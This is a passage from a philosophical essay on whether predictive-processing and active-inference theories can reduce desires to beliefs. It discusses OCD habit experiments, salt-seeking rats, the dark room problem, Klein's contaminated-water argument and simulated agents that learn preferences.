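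A more detailed reply appeals to policy precision. If dopamine sets how confident an agent is in its policies, a rat without dopamine might keep its preferences and its reactions to sugar but never become confident enough in any policy to carry it out. An oversensitive dopamine system would make the policy of taking a drug too precise whenever a reminder of the drug appeared. This fits the pattern well and treats everything as a probability or a precision, but it gives separate roles to predictions about what will happen and predictions about what to do. It also creates a difficulty for Krupnik, who puts an expectation of feeling better at the top of the hierarchy of desire. The most severe cravings would then have to come from an expectation that some people with those cravings say they don't have.

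### Acts that people believe are useless

Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder may know that flicking a light switch won't prevent a traffic accident and still feel compelled to flick it. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, describe an experiment that produced a similar mismatch between belief and action. Patients and healthy volunteers learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by responding to a warning signal for that wrist. After long training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The patients responded more often than the volunteers to the signal for the disconnected wrist, even though they rated a shock there as very unlikely. Earlier in training, before the response became routine, the patients could withhold it when it was pointless.

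When the experimenters asked the patients why they had kept responding, many called it a habit. Some said they thought they might still get a shock, although moments earlier they had rated this very unlikely. Gillan and Robbins suggest that obsessions can arise in this way. A person who feels an urge to clean that they can't explain may conclude that they must be afraid of contamination. Gillan and Robbins also think that in addiction, the experience of wanting a drug may sometimes be an explanation people give themselves for a habit.

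Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, measured what people believe and what they do in the same task. 27 patients with the disorder and 27 healthy volunteers chose when to press a space bar during 12 two-minute blocks. In each second, they could win 25 pence, with one probability if they pressed and another if they didn't. After each block, participants judged how far pressing had caused the wins.

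The patients' judgements were as good as the volunteers', but the patients pressed more when pressing had a weak effect. In one block, where pressing raised the chance of a win from zero to 30%, the patients pressed in 62% of the seconds and the volunteers in 49%. Vaghi and colleagues see this as a split between knowledge and action. But pressing cost nothing, so anyone who wanted the money should have pressed every second, and in this block the patients came closer to doing so. When pressing made no difference, the gap between the groups wasn't statistically significant. A later paper, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), gives another reason for caution about calling the extra presses a habit. The shock experiment is better evidence that people do things they believe are useless.

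It is less clear that these acts express desires. Gillan and Robbins describe people who want to stop and can't. If a habit persists against both belief and desire, we can learn little from it about whether the two are the same kind of state. A predictive theorist can treat the compulsion as a precise prediction of a movement, triggered by a signal, and the patient's insight as a separate, accurate prediction of the movement's effects. This explanation uses one kind of state, as an explanation of the nail-biter's habit would. But if the theorist also calls the first prediction a desire, it follows that patients desire the acts they want to stop. Krupnik accepts a similar conclusion, that people with disorders of motivation in some sense desire their disorders, despite the suffering these cause.

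### A sudden taste for salt

One experiment changes an animal's body while keeping its knowledge of the world fixed. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall. (This is a different Robinson from Berridge's co-author on addiction.) One lever appeared just before a tube delivered a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

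The experimenters then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats still hadn't tasted salt in this state. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. When the rats' sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the test day.

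The rats had learned that salt followed the lever, and this hadn't changed. They also hadn't learned from experience that salt was good. According to Robinson and Berridge, the rats combined a memory of the *sensation* of saltiness with their present bodily state to work out afresh how attractive the lever was. They use a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). Leaving aside later rewards, the model adds the lever's learned value to the logarithm of kappa, a factor that represents the state of the brain and body. If the learned value is −2 and kappa is 1, the lever's value stays at −2. If the lack of sodium raises kappa to 20, the value becomes −2 + 3, or 1.

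Precision alone couldn't produce this reversal. A rat that predicts it will avoid salt might hold that prediction more or less firmly when its sodium falls, but neither change would make it approach the salt, just as multiplying −2 by a positive number can't make it positive.

A better reply for a predictive theorist is that the rat also predicts a normal sodium level. Suppose it predicts a level of 10 with a precision of 1, the improbability of a very salty taste lowers an outcome's log-probability by 3, and drinking the salt water raises the level by 2. We can score each outcome as half the squared distance between its sodium level and 10, plus 3 if the taste is very salty. A lower score means a more probable outcome.

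| Sodium level | Total without salt | Total with salt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 0 | 5 |
| 5 (depleted) | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The rats avoid salt when their sodium is normal and seek it when their sodium is low, though none of their predictions has become steeper. They also began to like the taste. In over 80% of them, the lever alone brought on the licking movements that rats make for sugar. The reply therefore has to add that the penalty for a salty taste shrinks when sodium is low, which is a conditional regularity that a generative model can contain.

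This explanation uses a single scale of log-probability and no separate utilities. But the rat must not let its prediction of 10 influence its estimate of its present level. If it compromised between the prediction and the evidence by estimating 7.5, the total would be 3.125 with or without salt, and the rat would have no reason to approach the lever. The prediction makes the rat seek salt most effectively when the rat knows how far it is from the predicted level. The rat therefore needs both a target and an estimate, and evidence should change only the estimate.

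The salt experiment doesn't settle whether the target is a prediction. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a *drive function* that tracks how far the body is from balance. The arithmetic is close to that in the table, but the theory treats the distance as a need and calculates reward from it.

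### Separate predictions for states and policies

Yon and colleagues suggest a way to restore the distinction between beliefs and desires within predictive processing. In *deep temporal models*, an agent has some predictions about states of the world, which might be its beliefs, and others about actions it could carry out, which might be its desires. They would welcome this, but think it would give up part of the unity that made the theory attractive.

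Krupnik makes a related distinction between planning and reflexes, which fulfil predictions about the present moment. In an agent that plans, the brain lets an action begin by damping the sensory evidence that the body is still. Until then, the agent can consider the action without performing it. This removes the original conflict about the hand, because the woman can know that her hand is in her lap while she considers the policy of reaching for the cup.

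However, a prediction about an action is more like an intention than a desire. The woman can want coffee for an hour before she has any plan to get it, and she can want two drinks while intending to fetch only one. Something also has to make the policy of reaching more probable than the policy of sitting still, and in most current models that is the separate preference distribution. This reply therefore still describes everything as a probability, but it gives up the claim that one state is both belief and desire.

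### Tests against rival models

Recent experiments that compare active inference with other theories mostly use models of this later kind. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) fits an active-inference model and two kinds of reinforcement learning to each participant's choices. The active-inference model has one weight for reducing novelty and another for learning the hidden state of the environment. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (2024) compares eight active-inference models with seven reinforcement-learning models in healthy people and in people with these disorders. If an active-inference model fits best, that is evidence about how people learn and explore, but not that their desires are beliefs, because the model can represent what a person expects and what they prefer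 separately.

In a 2026 simulation study, *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, none of the active-inference models fitted the behaviour of two simple reinforcement learners well. So the objection that active inference can fit any behaviour doesn't hold for particular models, even if it holds for the general principle.

A test of the one-state claim would have to measure what people believe about something while they are acting to change it. In the cup example, the error that moves the arm is the same size as the woman's mistake about where her hand is. If the brain works like this, people should feel that their hand is closer to the cup than it really is just before it moves, and the size of this mistake should predict how hard they start to pull. If the brain keeps a separate target, they could pull hard while knowing exactly where their hand was.

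Research on the rubber hand illusion comes close to such a test. When people watch an experimenter stroke a fake hand while their own hidden hand is stroked at the same time, they come to feel that their hand is nearer to the fake one. They may also push towards it without meaning to. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) points out that damping could alter the relationship between the felt shift and the push. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the damping too. Otherwise, a weak correlation between where people feel their hand to be and how hard they push could mean either that the brain has two states or that it has one and the damping varies.

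## Where steep predictions come from and how they could change

The car in Friston's 2009 simulation climbed its hill because the experimenters taught it to expect the summit and then switched off its learning. No experimenter does this for animals, so if they act on steep predictions, those predictions must have another source. Something must also protect the predictions from evidence while still allowing them to change.

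### The dark room

An agent that aims only to avoid surprise could apparently go and stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would contradict its predictions. People get bored in such rooms within hours and don't seek them out. Critics of predictive processing call this mismatch the *dark room problem*.

Hunger doesn't obviously make the agent leave the room. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying in the dark and predicting his hunger perfectly: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

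In the 2009 paper, Friston and his co-authors accepted that heading for a dark room was "a nice description of going to bed", but argued that it couldn't last because the sleeper would eventually meet surprising states such as dehydration. Alexander (2018), in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, objects that everyone would then want to stay in bed as much as possible and get up only grudgingly to stay alive, which isn't how people behave. Friston's argument also doesn't explain why dehydration would surprise someone who can see it coming.

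*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives a better answer, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). The physicist distinguishes between how much an agent's sensations vary and how much they surprise that particular agent. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 at any waking moment, and divides the rest equally among ten kinds of lit scene. In the dark room its sensations never vary, but each has a surprise of −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Outdoors, if the ten scenes are equally common, its sensations vary a great deal but their average surprise is only 2.3, so the animal should leave the room. An animal that gave darkness a probability of 0.98 would have a surprise of only 0.02 in the room and should stay, as animals adapted to caves do.

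On this account, evolution has given people a model that predicts varied and stimulating surroundings. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) adds bodily examples, such as an innate aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, and notes that experience can shape other priors.

Natural selection might produce a steep prediction of this kind. Suppose animals differ in how firmly they expect to be well hydrated. Those that expect it most firmly search hardest for water when they are dehydrated, so more of their offspring survive and inherit the expectation. The expectation spreads because it makes animals search, and it could spread even in a desert where it was usually false. A belief about where the water is, by contrast, helps an animal only if it is roughly true. Evolved desires are therefore selected for usefulness and learned beliefs for accuracy, even if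 the brain stores both in the same form.

### Predicting whatever one does

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave the room if it predicted that it wouldn't linger there. They object that the same kind of explanation could account for anything. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it would fit any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of self-prediction.

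Thornton had raised a similar worry in the 2012 conversation. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match, all built to minimise surprise but with different ways of assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third avoids areas without texture and wanders until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. "Minimise surprise" describes all four, so we can't use it alone to predict which behaviour to expect.

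Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark doubts that this narrows the options enough, since many kinds of animal live successfully in the same wood. Friston and colleagues end the conversation without agreeing on how much of the human mind the principle can explain.

Sun and Firestone's objection is weaker for bodily needs, where biology gives independent evidence of what an animal expects. For example, a biologist who knows that a fish's ancestors lived in caves for thousands of generations can predict that the fish will tolerate darkness.

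### Optimism and the comfortable room

In their 2020 reply, Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that a successful agent's predictions must be optimistic. A starving person's body still expects adequate glucose during a famine, and this expectation keeps the person looking for food. They suggest that optimism helps at higher levels too. Most people rate themselves above average at complex tasks, and people with clinical depression seem to be more realistic and less motivated. But too much optimism quickly leads to disappointment, so the agent's expectations about itself must also be fairly realistic.

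In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a room that meets all the body's expectations, with a drip that keeps the blood in balance, a thermostat set to the right temperature, and so on. People would still leave. A defender can reply that people also expect to see friends and go on hikes. But Sun and Firestone ask what makes these predictions *optimistic*. An ascetic might be optimistic in predicting a day of solitary meditation, and someone else in predicting a feast. Each prediction is optimistic because the person wants what it predicts, so the explanation seems to rely on the desires it was meant to replace.

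*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends the view that surprise depends on the agent's model, but it also criticises this use of "optimism". An agent that expected to sit in the dark would seek out dark rooms for the same reason that others leave them, and it would be odd to call that agent optimistic. Defenders of this view could drop the word and refer only to what an agent's model predicts. That would remove the circularity, but they would still have to explain why the ascetic and the feaster predict different things.

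In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on curiosity instead. Leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns helps it predict better later. Sun and Firestone reply that people replay songs they know by heart, and that someone with a terminal illness may finally take the trip they have always wanted, even though they have little time left for their predictions to improve.

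Models with a separate preference distribution avoid the difficulty. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* observes that a person in such a model leaves the dark room because people don't expect to spend long periods there, though a bat might stay. But the modeller supplied those preferences, so the model doesn't explain how an agent without a modeller would acquire them.

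### The contaminated water

Klein's chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* discusses where steep predictions come from and then how they change. Junker and colleagues set out the argument using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make a thirsty woman drink, this prediction has to persist despite the evidence that she isn't drinking. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change.

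Making the prediction steeper only delays its loss. Suppose a hiker is 99.9% sure that she drinks when she is thirsty, a log-odds of 6.9, and that each thirsty hour without a drink is twice as likely if she isn't someone who drinks when thirsty. Each such hour lowers the log-odds by 0.69, so after ten hours she is at even odds and losing the prediction that makes her search for water. Doubling the initial log-odds gives her another ten hours. Yet if the first tap she finds has a sign warning that the water is contaminated, the sign should stop her drinking from it at once, however steep the prediction is.

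One solution is to make the prediction impossible to revise. Junker and colleagues cite Alex Miller Tate's 2021 theory as explaining motivation through unrevisable predictions, and note that a prediction could be unrevisable because it is so precise that no amount of error would change it. But high precision only delays revision, as the temperature example showed. Even with a precision of a million, nine million readings of 35 °C would lower the prediction from 37 °C to 35.2 °C, which at one reading a second takes about 104 days. Only infinite precision, or something that blocks the evidence, would protect the prediction for a lifetime. An unrevisable prediction of this sort explains why thirst keeps driving the hiker to look for water, but by itself it doesn't explain why the sign stops her from drinking.

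A defender could write the exception into the prediction: "when I am thirsty I drink water, unless it is contaminated". But this exception has its own exceptions. A thirsty person may drink contaminated water if she has boiled it, or if she will otherwise die of thirst. She may also refuse clean water because she is fasting, or because a child needs it more. With 20 such true-or-false conditions, there are over a million combinations, and the person might behave differently in any of them. New conditions also keep turning up, so the list is never complete.

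Sun and Firestone ask how the prediction could come to include exceptions. If it can't be revised, a person can't have added them by learning, and nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. They also doubt that a prediction with enough exceptions would still be a mechanism that produces behaviour. It might only describe what people turn out to do.

Junker and colleagues argue that the rule for changing the prediction can't be Bayesian, because under Bayes's rule long periods of thirst would count against the prediction, just as contamination would. But this doesn't follow if the prediction is "when I am thirsty *and there is water*, I drink", since ten dry hours in the hills would then be no evidence against it. That condition is another item on the list, however, so this reply doesn't help keep the list short.

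A Humean has less to explain, because on that view the hiker keeps her beliefs about herself and changes what she wants, so that she now prefers bottled water to tap water. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, had already judged that the predictive solutions to the dark room problem were either "empirically inadequate or computationally intractable". The same criticism applies to predictive explanations of the hiker's choice of water, since a fixed prediction gets her behaviour wrong and one that lists every exception is too large for a brain to hold.

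Klein (2020), in the short unpublished note *Predictive Processing*, adds a complaint about speed. A level of the brain that receives only errors has to guess, check and guess again. If each error amounts to "wrong", it is like a parent offering a fussy toddler one food after another. More detailed errors would speed this up, but a detailed enough signal would take as much capacity as a full description of what is there. Klein accepts that saving capacity is sometimes worth the delay, as in the control of movement, but not for an animal that has just seen a lion.

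### Learning preferences by counting

Perhaps agents could learn what they want as they learn everything else. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference: demystified and compared*, tried this with an agent that had a preference distribution but nothing in it. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) writes out a rule of the same kind. The agent keeps a count for each outcome and updates it after each observation:

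new count = old count + learning rate × observation

Each time an outcome occurs, the agent adds the learning rate to that outcome's count and leaves the other counts unchanged. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. Suppose three outcomes each start with a count of 1, and the learning rate is 1. If the agent meets the first outcome five times, the counts become 6, 1 and 1, and its preference for that outcome rises from 0.33 to 0.75. The agent could learn how often the outcome occurs in the same way.

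Sajid and colleagues put their agents on a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. They first gave the agents a fixed preference under which finding the Frisbee was about 3,000 times as probable as falling in the hole. These agents scored 99.9 out of 100 on average. Agents with no preferences and no way of learning any scored 50, because they ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee.

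Then they removed the fixed preferences and let the agents learn. Agents that could learn only about the lake explored it efficiently and didn't revisit any square on their first trip. Agents that could learn only preferences came to prefer and seek whatever they kept running into, which was the Frisbee for some and the hole for others. In ten further runs, the agents learned about both the lake and their preferences, and after five trials they were going straight to the hole.

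Early luck can decide what the agent comes to prefer, because its choices produce the evidence for its preferences. Suppose an agent can choose only between the hole and the Frisbee, always reaches the one it chooses, and starts with a count of 1 for each. If the precision of its policies is 1, it chooses each outcome with a probability equal to that outcome's share of the counts, so after one fall into the hole, the probability that it chooses the hole again is 2/3. In the long run, the proportion of its choices that go to the hole is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. If the precision is 2, one fall raises the probability of choosing the hole to 0.8, and the agent eventually chooses only one of the two.

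Sajid and colleagues don't regard the hole-seekers as failures, because they argue that an agent in active inference succeeds if it develops a consistent way of behaving and persists over time, whatever an observer thinks. They also suggest that the outcomes an agent can achieve are the ones that keep it viable. But the hole-seekers persist only because they can't starve or freeze on the simulated lake. An animal can easily go hungry, and a rule that made it prefer hunger after a bad winter would soon kill it. The rule also brings back the dark-room problem, since an agent that spent enough time in a dark room would learn to prefer it.

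### A village with one restaurant

Junker and colleagues move the same agent to an Italian village with a single restaurant. It can't read the menu and doesn't know what it likes, so at first it tries each dish in turn. Then it orders at random and learns its preferences by keeping a tally of its orders. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to favour spaghetti, which adds to the tally. Eventually it concludes that it is the kind of agent that enjoys spaghetti, and happily eats it for the rest of its life.

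The tally doesn't record how the food tastes. Suppose there are ten dishes, each with a count of 1, and the agent eats a delicious fish one evening and disgusting tripe the next. Both now have a count of 2 out of 12, so the agent likes them equally, whereas a person would know the difference after one bite. Junker and colleagues add that some preferences, such as the aversion to pain, don't come from repeated experience, and that real diners may get tired of spaghetti.

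Their deeper objection is that this agent can hardly come to like one thing and expect another. It stores beliefs and preferences separately, but if the same observations change both by the same rule, the two should converge. They can take several months to do so, though. Suppose the agent has eaten spaghetti 100 times and moves to a village that serves only fish. It soon expects fish there, because it keeps separate counts for what each restaurant serves, but it goes on preferring spaghetti until it has eaten about 100 plates of fish. Its preferences differ from its expectations only because the preferences are out of date, and the agent still has no way to dislike what it always gets.

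Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive theorists must either use one rule for all learning and fail to explain how people learn what to want, or add a rule for preferences that responds to value instead of frequency. In a reinforcement learner, for instance, eating the fish would raise the value of ordering it and eating the tripe would lower the value of ordering it, while the agent's forecast of what the kitchen can serve stayed the same. The mathematics of active inference allows such a rule, but adding it would mean giving up the hope of explaining the whole mind with prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

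### Fixed needs and flexible plans

Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest a more promising arrangement, in which some predictions about the body have high precision from birth and predictions higher in the hierarchy are more flexible. People acquire the flexible ones by repeating actions, adopting the expectations of parents and peers, and finding that a course of action reduces their prediction errors faster than expected.

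This handles the contaminated water well, because the hiker doesn't need a fixed prediction about drinking. Suppose her fixed predictions are that she isn't thirsty and isn't ill. Ordinary thirst lowers an outcome's log-probability by 2, severe dehydration by 10 and illness by 6. Drinking ends the thirst but may make her ill, so she chooses the option with the smaller expected reduction in log-probability.

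| Situation | Chance that drinking makes her ill | Penalty for drinking | Penalty for waiting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tap | 1% | 0.06 | 2 | Drinks |
| Warning sign | 80% | 4.8 | 2 | Waits |
| Warning sign, but she has boiled the water | 2% | 0.12 | 2 | Drinks |
| Warning sign, and she is severely dehydrated | 80% | 4.8 | 10 | Drinks |

The sign changes what she believes the water would do to her, which changes her behaviour. Nobody has to add exceptions for boiled water or severe dehydration, because they follow from the same few fixed predictions and her knowledge of the world. Klein's list of conditions was endless because Klein attached them to an action instead of to the outcomes the action is meant to achieve.

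The arrangement works only if evidence can't change the fixed predictions. Suppose a chronic illness has made the hiker unwell every day for ten years. She rightly expects to be unwell tomorrow, and she needs that forecast to plan her day. If the same evidence had changed her fixed prediction of health, illness would no longer carry a penalty, and she would have no reason to avoid contaminated water. So, like the rats that suddenly sought salt, she needs both a forecast that experience can change and a fixed target.

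The flexible predictions also need something besides frequency. Assuming that people take up goals that reduce their errors faster than expected would repair the restaurant example. The fish and the tripe would no longer count equally, because only a good meal brings the diner closer to the body's fixed predictions. But many reinforcement learners also learn the value of an action from a "better than expected" signal. When that signal is measured against targets that experience can't change, it comes close to the separate rule for preferences that Junker and colleagues asked for.

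Fasts and hunger strikes are harder to explain, because they move the body away from its fixed predictions. Van de Cruys and colleagues' account of the hunger striker, in which other expectations outweigh the body's, could also explain why someone from a family that fasts expects to fast. It doesn't explain why the child of two heavy smokers resolves never to smoke. She has seen her parents light thousands of cigarettes and is confident they will light another, but neither fact explains why she treats their smoking as a warning.
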